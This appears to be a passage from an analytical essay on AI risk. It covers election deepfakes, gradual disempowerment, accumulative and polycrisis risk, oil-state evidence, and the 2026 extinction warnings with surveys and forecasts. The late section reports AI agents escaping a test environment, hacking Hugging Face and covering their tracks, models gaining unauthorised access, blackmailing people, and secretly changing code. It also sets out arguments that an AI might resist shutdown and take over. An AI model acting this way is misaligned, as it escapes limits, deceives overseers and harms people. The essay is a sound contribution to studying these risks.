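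For now, the best explanation for 2024 seems to be that the forecast was exaggerated. If most deceptive fakes could have been made cheaply without AI, restrictions on AI can't have prevented much deception, and plenty of false stories circulated during the campaign anyway. Precautions may still have stopped particular tricks. For instance, the charges over the Biden call probably deterred imitators, but one case can't show how many there would have been. The Forum wrote that falsehoods "may" disrupt elections, which is easy to defend, but its first-place ranking sounded like a measurement of danger, and the evidence didn't justify that much alarm.

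The warning about persuasion looks more premature than exaggerated. Chatbots can now out-argue champion debaters, which few people could have shown in 2024. The main remaining barrier is that voters don't want to listen to them. It could weaken if people come to rely on chatbots for news. Fakes are also improving, and a Republican strategist told KPBS that by 2028 voters won't be able to tell AI ads from real ones.

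One election without serious disruption from AI is weak evidence about later ones. If AI had a 10% chance of seriously disrupting each major election, a single election would still avoid disruption nine times out of ten, and seven in a row would do so about half the time. The 2026 midterms were also a poor test of small effects, because an effect that could decide a close race would go unnoticed in a landslide. Officials would also have little time to correct a false story about polling places that spread on the morning of the vote.

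Quiet elections also don't show that trust is intact. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't capture. That loss would matter most as part of a wider decline. Fakes can contribute to the loss of trust by giving politicians an excuse to dismiss genuine recordings, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

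Warnings about fakes may also add to distrust. According to *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper on the alarm about AI and elections, 84% of people in an eight-country survey were worried about AI. Chauchard and Garimella argue that exaggerated warnings make it easier to pass off real evidence as fake. If so, the people who raised the alarm in 2024 may have helped prevent some deception while adding to the distrust they predicted. Researchers could test for this effect by warning a random half of a group about deepfakes, showing everyone a genuine video, and comparing how many in each half believe it.

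## How gradual harms could add up to a catastrophe

Harms such as pollution, lost entry-level jobs and distrust of the news are serious, but each falls well short of a catastrophe on its own because a stable society can absorb it. The argument that they could lead to a catastrophe is much stronger if they combine, or if they slowly weaken people's ability to correct them. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, and there might be no obvious disaster until it was too late to recover.

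### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that they depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a religion needs believers to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

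Their argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, judgement and consent.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in almost all of these roles.
3. Companies, governments and individuals adopt it, because those who refuse fall behind.
4. Institutions then need people less, which weakens both dependence and deliberate control.
5. A loss of influence in one institution makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
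6. Eventually people can no longer command enough resources or power to reverse the change.

The economy is the clearest example. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Suppose household spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold, because AI companies were buying chips, land and power from one another. Households would be twice as rich, but their share of spending would fall from 70% to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It could become absolute if AI companies outbid households for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities.

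Their argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so ideologies that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some of those models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney still spread through people, who posted the conversations because they found them interesting.

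The fifth step is the most alarming part of the argument because it suggests that remedies can backfire. If wages collapsed, voters might ask the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate problem, but people would become dependent on the government while it was becoming less dependent on them. AI companies could also spend their profits lobbying for rules that made them more profitable.

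Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to be permanent because people would also lose the means to correct it, though they don't identify a date or threshold beyond which it couldn't be reversed. Even the worst governments of the past relied on human workers, officials and soldiers, and could collapse when they failed to meet basic needs. A government that relied on machines instead could survive even if it failed to meet those needs. If this happened worldwide, it would be a severe disruption of the political order, and therefore a catastrophe by Chin's definition, even if nobody died. If it were also permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe.

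They give no probability but quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control and die out as a result, probably by 2050. This is his personal estimate, and neither the probability nor the date can be derived from the six steps.

### Fragile societies and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, typically a superintelligent AI seizing control. In an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

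Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of capacity to cope, harms from AI remove 6 points a year, and repairs restore 5. After 30 years it has 70 points left, and a shock that removes 80 points would destroy it, although it would have survived the same shock at the start. If repairs restored 6 points a year, the harms could continue indefinitely without accumulating. An argument that gradual harms could add up to a catastrophe therefore needs evidence about the rate of repair as well as a list of harms.

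Kasirzadeh describes a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and years of false stories make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

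The scenario is coherent, but it doesn't show that small harms alone can destroy a civilisation. Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest perturbation" could be enough to set off a collapse, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be an extraordinary disaster in any society. The cyberattack is also a direct harm. The indirect harms, unemployment and distrust, explain why people fail to recover from it, which is a smaller but still important role.

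To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. The COVID-19 pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread quickly, since a local outbreak soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. But although the pandemic killed millions of people, the world's governments and food supplies did not collapse, and global connections also let scientists share data and countries ship vaccines. Interconnection speeds up both damage and recovery, and it isn't obvious which it speeds up more.

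The loss would become irreversible at a critical threshold, beyond which failures cause further failures faster than anyone can fix them. Kasirzadeh leaves it to later research to find these thresholds, so nobody can yet say how close any society is to one.

### Harms that make one another worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. For example, if job losses alone did 10 units of damage and disinformation alone did 10, the two together might do 30. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make one another much worse, and that the total could be an existential catastrophe.

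Bales gives a general reason to expect this, which is that some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with others. There are four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality create a large group with little stake in the existing order, and the resulting unrest weakens the government.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention. During the pandemic, British hospitals at times had little capacity left for anything else.
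- Rich people can buy protection, such as private hospitals and guarded neighbourhoods, so those with the most power have the least reason to act.
- False information prevents people from agreeing on what the problems are.

This mechanism is more convincing than the 2040 scenario because each part of it has happened before without AI. It also needs fewer assumptions about technology. Bales assumes that, at first, no single country or company dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and nobody builds an AI with unlimited ambitions.

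The process could end in three ways. A few people, companies or states might gain extreme power and use AI surveillance and weapons to keep it. Or people might hand most decisions to competing AI systems that pursued measurable targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human welfare. No group could then stop using AI without losing to groups that kept using it. Finally, society might be so weakened that an AI seeking power would succeed where it would otherwise have failed. In each case, the loss becomes permanent once everyone who wants to reverse it is too weak or too disorganised to do so.

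Bales claims only that this outcome is plausible enough to deserve study, and chooses to concentrate on how things could go wrong. Bales acknowledges that harms can also limit one another. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to stricter regulation. Something similar may already be happening with data centres, where higher electricity bills and polluted air have increased local opposition. That opposition delays construction and could slow the automation of jobs. A full account would include such effects, and nobody has yet shown that they are weaker than the effects that make harms worse.

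### From wages to political power

Figures make it easier to judge the steps from lost jobs to lost political power. A hypothetical country has a national income of $1,000 billion and taxes wages at 35% and income from capital, such as profits, at 20%. AI then replaces most of its workers, while total income stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 billion | $200 billion |
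| Income from capital | $400 billion | $800 billion |
| Tax on wages | $210 billion | $70 billion |
| Tax on capital | $80 billion | $160 billion |
| Total revenue | $290 billion | $230 billion |
| Share of revenue from wages | 72% | 30% |

First, the government's revenue falls by 21%, just as more people need help. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this effect for the 27 EU countries using 2023 data. When automation lowers labour's share of income, deficits grow because governments tax labour more heavily than capital. However, output and wages both rise in the paper's main scenario, and growth can make up the difference. In the imaginary country, national income would have to grow by 26% to restore the lost revenue.

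Otherwise the government could raise its tax on capital from 20% to 27.5%, but it might have trouble collecting it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that a robot stays in its factory, where the government can tax it, while most of the profit from AI comes from intellectual property. A foreign company can charge its local branch a licence fee for that property and record the profit in another country. In the simulation, a tax on robots missed most of the lasting gains from automation, whereas a levy on AI profits reached them wherever the servers were. A country without such a levy might have to bargain with a handful of foreign companies.

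Suppose the government does collect the tax. It would then get about three-quarters of its revenue from capital, mostly from AI companies. A general strike would once have threatened $210 billion in wage taxes and much of the country's output, but would now threaten far less of both. If the companies want cheaper power and voters want lower bills, the government has more to lose by offending the companies than the voters.

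But citizens still have their votes. To take those away as well, a government would have to cancel or rig elections, or make them meaningless, and get away with it. Governments have always needed people such as police and soldiers to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Automated surveillance and weapons could remove that check. The point of no return, which could not be identified from tax figures, would come when a government that had lost an election could stay in office without the consent of any large group of people.

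*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because autonomous agents lack loyalty and can break the law or undermine the regime. Governments that rely on economic growth for their legitimacy would also suffer if that growth made their citizens' labour worthless. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI-run dictatorship would be stable, but citizens would not necessarily regain power if the regime lost control of its machines.

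### Evidence from oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from outside sources, such as oil revenue, rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of what happens when a government needs its people less. If they are right, oil wealth should make governments less accountable.

The evidence on dictatorships mostly agrees. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reports that no country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. It also cites a statistical review of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

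Some evidence suggests that taxation is part of the reason. In a field experiment in the Blora district of Indonesia, a taxation treatment led people to monitor public officials more closely, but a windfall treatment did not. Surveys in 15 African countries found that as revenue from natural resources rose, people saw tax enforcement as less strict and were less likely to demand democracy. But Ross calls the international evidence for this mechanism somewhat fragile, and oil might protect dictators in other ways, such as by paying for repression.

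The main challenge came from Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resources to harm democracy. Haber and Menaldo argued that earlier studies had mistaken the effects of other differences between countries for effects of oil. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that both sides were partly right. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it.

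Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry and could spend it on tax cuts and favours. If AI follows the same pattern, its effect on democracy will depend on whether governments or companies receive the profits. As long as the profits stay with companies that are hard to tax, governments will still need their citizens' money, and the greater danger may be the companies' own political power.

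*Position* (2026) argues that governments must tax AI by the token (the small unit of text that models process) before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a token tax would itself make governments more dependent on AI revenue. The paper also claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong and obscures how rentier states work. Rulers of these states often stay in power by spending generously on their citizens, so people can be comfortable and still have no say in how they are governed.

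The evidence is much weaker for countries that are already democratic, which matter most to the argument about AI. Some studies Ross reviews found that oil made democracies more stable, some found no effect, and some found that it could help bring down democracies in poorer countries. Within the United States, Brazil and Argentina, windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer, which is a much milder effect than the end of elections. In *Natural Resources*, van der Ploeg (2011) names Norway and Botswana as countries that managed their natural wealth well. Norway was a stable democracy with capable institutions before it found oil, and many countries now adopting AI are too.

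The danger from AI may still be greater than the example of oil states suggests, because those states need human police, soldiers and officials. No country has ever replaced all of these people, so we have no historical evidence of what would happen if one did. The comparison with oil supports the conclusion that a government with an independent source of money finds it easier to remain undemocratic, but it provides little evidence that established democracies would collapse.

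### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so those who fear losing their jobs or rights are likely to organise while they can still strike, sue and vote. They have begun to do so: most Americans oppose a data centre nearby, and about 30 states have passed laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements.

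Kulveit and colleagues do expect some people to notice the danger but doubt that people can coordinate well enough to stop it. A country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and the more a rule reduces profits, the more companies gain by evading it. This reply is convincing about rival armies, since no government wants to be the first to disarm, but less convincing about domestic policy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as one that bent government and culture to its interests. It did so for decades, and many people died as a result, but many countries eventually banned tobacco advertising and restricted smoking in public places.

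The tobacco example also shows the limits of Jedlička's objection. Smokers and their doctors kept their votes throughout, so the late correction didn't matter politically. If AI gradually took away the means of correction, a delay of several decades could be fatal. Courts are vulnerable in the same way, because a ruling only matters if somebody will enforce it against the government.

Jedlička does not conclude that resistance would make the future safe. Opposition makes violent conflict more likely, even though it reduces the chance of a smooth decline. The expectation of very powerful AI might itself cause a sudden social rupture, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

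### Slow adoption and stronger institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because it takes time to invent methods, turn them into products and get people to use them. Only about a quarter of American businesses use AI so far, which fits this view. If the view is right, an economy that hardly needs people is a long way off.

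Slow adoption weakens any forecast with an early date, such as Critch's or the 2040 scenario. It weakens the argument of Kulveit and colleagues less, because they expect the change to be incremental. A slow loss would give people extra decades to react, but they may not use them, because each step is easier to ignore.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out what they think people should do with that time. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. They reject the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and note that some of the AI industry's harshest critics hold this view too. They also reject the opposite view, that society should force technology to fit its existing professions and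 rules.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, and they want to find out whether trials could be made faster and more efficient. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. They favour a broad range of defences and consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

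Resilience is a good answer to accumulative risk because it raises the rate of repair. In the earlier illustration, one extra point of repair a year was enough to stop the decline. Resilience also works against harms that nobody predicted. A hospital that can operate without its computers is safer whether they fail because of a cyberattack, a blackout or a faulty update. Kasirzadeh proposes a compatible measure, a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share signs of trouble, much as financial regulators do.

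Institutional reform is harder to reconcile with the fears of Kulveit and colleagues, because some of the bottlenecks it could remove are people who can refuse. An agency that lets AI replace part of a drug trial may save lives without reducing citizens' influence. A court that lets AI approve search warrants would save time, but it would also remove a judge who might have refused. Reformers therefore need to separate delays that only waste time from those that protect people, and Kapoor and colleagues' general case for reform doesn't show which delays are which.

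Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's success at tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents. Replacing people in "almost all" roles would require success at open-ended work such as governing, so the gap is a real barrier for now, but companies are working hard to close it.

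### Whether shared ownership would be enough

If AI shifts income from workers to owners, one remedy is to make everyone an owner. In the imaginary country, workers lost $400 billion in wages. If they had owned no capital before and then received half of the country's capital, it would earn them $400 billion, replacing the lost wages. They would also get shareholder votes, which a government payment wouldn't give them.

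Shared ownership would prevent much of the poverty in these scenarios, but it would be less effective at preserving influence. Shareholders can't strike as workers can, and they own only what courts and police will protect. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to new entrepreneurs, because other kinds of capital grew faster. But the landowners kept their rights and livelihoods. If that is the right precedent, people could lose a great deal of relative influence without suffering a catastrophe.

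### What would count as evidence

A sceptic could reasonably object that the argument fits any outcome. Kulveit and colleagues can treat falling wages as evidence that people are losing influence, but they can also reply that prosperity is hiding the loss if wages rise. They even include a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. Kasirzadeh's unspecified thresholds cause the same problem, because a society that hasn't collapsed may just not have reached one.

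This flexibility is a good reason not to treat the whole argument as established, but evidence could still show that individual steps are wrong. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring, and Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements. The table includes some of these measurements and adds others.

| Sign | Would support the argument | Would weaken it | Measured so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | It falls far below 60% as AI spreads | It holds steady even where AI does much of the work | Yes, for over a century |
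| AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital | It grows while household spending shrinks as a share | It grows and households keep their share | No standard measure |
| Governments' response to voters as wage taxes shrink | They ignore majorities more often | They respond as before | For oil and other windfalls, but not for AI |
| Major decisions and spending by AI without human approval | They increase, and people can't reverse them | People regularly overrule or withdraw the AI | Only in isolated cases |
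| People needed to run the police and army | Numbers fall while these forces grow stronger | Humans keep the roles in which they can refuse orders | Staff numbers, but not AI's effect on them |
| Interaction between harms | Places that lose jobs to AI also cope worse with false stories or cyberattacks | Each harm runs its course separately | No |
| Recovery from shocks | Each recovery takes longer than the last | Recoveries stay quick or get quicker | Single incidents, but no trend due to AI |

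Researchers have mostly measured signs of the early steps. Employment of young workers has fallen behind in the jobs most exposed to AI, and chatbots can out-argue champion debaters. These findings make the early steps more credible, but they don't show that governments are becoming less responsive or that societies are recovering more slowly, and the case for catastrophe depends on those later steps.

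Researchers could start testing one of the later steps now, the claim that governments neglect residents when their tax revenue comes from elsewhere. Some American counties get a large part of their revenue from taxing data centres, which employ few people once they are built. Studies have compared how long local officials stay in office with and without oil windfalls. A similar comparison for data centre counties could show whether officials there become harder to remove or less responsive to residents. If officials stayed just as responsive even where data centres supplied most of the revenue, this step would look much weaker. That result wouldn't apply to the effects of automated police or soldiers, because county officials don't command an army.

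## The extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, perhaps by the end of the decade, and one of them put the chance above 10% within ten years. This is much faster than the gradual decline that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe, which nobody can date. It would be a direct harm, since an AI system would do the killing, but many critics consider the warning the prime example of exaggeration about AI.

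The warning concerned AI far more capable than today's, and the argument behind it deserves an answer. The 10% estimate has much less support, because it is one researcher's judgement and is well above the typical expert's estimate in surveys. Some press accounts exaggerated the warning by leaving out the researcher's comments on current models.

### What the researchers said

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything.

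Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI behave as people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. But Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he rated the risk from existing models as low. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said more senior employees tended to be more worried. The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, about the 10%. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as saying that it was "not an unreasonable estimate", that 1% would be "very foolish", and that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk.

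The four did not make the same claim:

| Speaker | Outcome | Deadline | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Everyone dies | End of the decade | "Could", as the belief of people who build AI |
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or something similarly bad | Possibly the next few years | "Could" |
| Hinton | Everyone dies | Ten years | 10% is not unreasonable |

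Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). A few days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict safety rules. On 16 September, Hinton briefed senators at the Capitol.

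Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres and electricity bills had made the public more willing to believe the worst about AI. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of a warning's audience is not evidence of whether it is true.

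The claimed harm is as large as a harm to living people can be. A 10% chance that all 8 billion people die is equivalent to 800 million deaths on average. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses this reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) to explain why small reductions in the risk matter. He calculates that lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average. The harm would also be easier to attribute to AI than it was for jobs or emissions. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be little doubt that AI was a cause, although the people who built it would share the responsibility.

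### The argument and the recent incidents

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out the case for expecting extinction. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. The argument has four steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very probably act in pursuit of goals.
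3. Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

They conclude that we should expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Coxon worried particularly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little human help. That would leave people less time to notice and correct a mistake at the third step.

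An AI could harm people without hating them. Hinton argues that it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Almost any task is easier to finish if nobody switches you off and you control more resources. A system that is good at finding ways to finish tasks might therefore resist its operators, even if nobody trained it to.

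The first step has the most support. Within about a year, AI went from never having beaten a professional at the board game Go to never losing to the best players. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike politics or war, but AI has since overtaken people at many less clearly defined tasks, including persuasion.

Critics often attack the second step. Gowers used to argue that an AI would have to be able to want things before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks that people who rely on initial objections like this one should look up the replies. In *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), the writer Richard Seymour defends a version of the objection, arguing that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He says its "goals" are only our description of its regular behaviour, so they cannot cause it to form new goals.

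Seymour may be right about what happens inside a model, but the argument depends only on how the model behaves. A chess program will take your queen even though it doesn't want to win in the way a person does. The question is whether AI systems will overcome obstacles, including human ones, to complete a task, and recent incidents suggest that they sometimes do.

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), the agents had been told not to use the internet, worked together although they were supposed to be isolated, and tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*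 adds that testers had deliberately switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards and that mistakes in setting up the tests contributed. In separate experiments, models blackmailed people and secretly changed code, but nobody was harmed because the situations were simulated.

These incidents are good evidence that AI systems can pursue a task in ways their developers forbade, but weak evidence for the fourth step. The agents were trying to do well on a test, people found out, and nobody has reported that the agents tried to keep themselves running indefinitely. An AI that meant to kill everyone would also have to overcome the physical obstacles RAND's team identified. Hinton told the BBC that an AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people". The experiments on persuasion give this some support, but most of the effect on people's opinions wore off within months.

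Coxon himself thinks people could still stop the process. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* reports that he called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and that such incidents had made him more hopeful about agreements between American companies. He was less hopeful about preventing a worldwide race, and thought that preventing one might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Competition is the main obstacle to stopping, because each company expects its rivals to carry on if it stops.

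### Whether the number means anything

A personal probability measures how strongly somebody believes something. A person who gives an event a 10% chance should consider it fair to bet $1 on it for a profit of $9. We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities by seeing whether it rains on about a tenth of the days with a 10% forecast. We can't check a probability of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be alive afterward to compare it with the forecast.

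Even so, some personal probabilities are better founded than others. A forecaster can break the event into steps and give evidence for each, build up a record on related questions, and explain what would change the estimate. Breaking it up also shows where people disagree. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that a company will build a superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that it then escapes human control, and a 50% chance that it then kills everyone:

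0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%

A sceptic who put the three chances at 20%, 20% and 10% would get 0.4%. The two people's estimates differ by a factor of 25, although they differ by at most a factor of five on any step. These figures are only illustrative, and Hubinger may have reasoned quite differently.

Jensen Huang of NVIDIA says Hinton's number is not based on science or research, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese article about an interview Hinton gave in October. The newsletter Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says the predictions are guesswork that looks mathematical when expressed as a percentage.

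This charge bears on the claim as well as the speaker, because giving a number implies some precision. Hinton's figures have varied a great deal. Bensinger and colleagues quote him giving a 10% chance within 20 years and, in April 2024, a risk of more than 50%. In the October interview he said 10 to 20% over the next few decades. He replied to Huang that he was not making a prediction, only conveying that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

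That is a reasonable defence of the warning but not of the number. If 10% is only meant to convey that the risk is serious, 2% would do that just as well. The difference between 10% and 2% matters when governments weigh the risk against the harm a remedy might do, such as a long pause delaying new medicines.

The objection also applies to reassuring numbers. If nobody can calculate the risk, there is no calculation showing that it is close to zero, and Huang would need some other reason to dismiss it. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", which accurately reports a belief, but anyone who repeats that belief as a measurement is exaggerating.

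### What surveys and forecasters say

Well-informed people give very different estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, so the numbers lack the some support that independent agreement would provide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It adds that people use "doom" to mean different things, including extinction and a permanent loss of human power.

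Asking everyone the same question avoids part of this problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A few very high answers can produce such a gap. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% but the mean is 14.5%.

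The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports that four versions of the question gave medians between 5% and 10%, so the result doesn't depend much on the wording. But respondents disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of answers to the main question ranging from 0% to 70%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that reported this as researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. They left out disempowerment, which people could survive. The question also had no deadline. Extinction within ten years is only one of the outcomes it covers, so a researcher who answered 5% can't consistently give that outcome more than 5%. Hubinger's estimate is therefore at least twice the highest the median researcher could have given. Some researchers may have raised their estimates since 2023, as AI has improved faster than most people expected.

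The newest expert forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to predict important events, surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. That is a much lower threshold than extinction. The median expert's forecasts depend heavily on how quickly AI improves before 2030:

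| Chance of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Rapid" here means that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Even if progress is that rapid, the median expert sees a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger sees at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in less than half that time.

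The panel still takes the danger seriously, though. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100, so AI would account for most of that risk. The experts also see a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. They see a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some expect smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a larger one.

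Discussion doesn't seem to narrow the disagreement much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, spent months trying to persuade one another. The two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI still differed about tenfold. In a later project by the institute, 22 people worked together to find out why they disagreed. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

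Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how quickly AI will improve, but a weaker reason to distrust their view that even a very capable AI would probably not kill everyone, because that depends on more than how fast AI improves. Across all 38 resolved questions, the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others.

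AI models give far more uniform answers about the risk than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the researchers' question in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers don't independently confirm Hubinger's figure, because the models learned from what people have written, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Because the answers are so uniform, someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may think people agree about it more than they do.

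### Criti-hype and the marketing charge

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a critic who warns that an app can control people's minds repeats the boast its maker uses to sell advertising. Seymour applies the idea to warnings of extinction. A machine that could destroy humanity sounds worth an enormous investment, and a company can also use the danger as an excuse to build it, on the grounds that somebody worse will if conscientious people don't.

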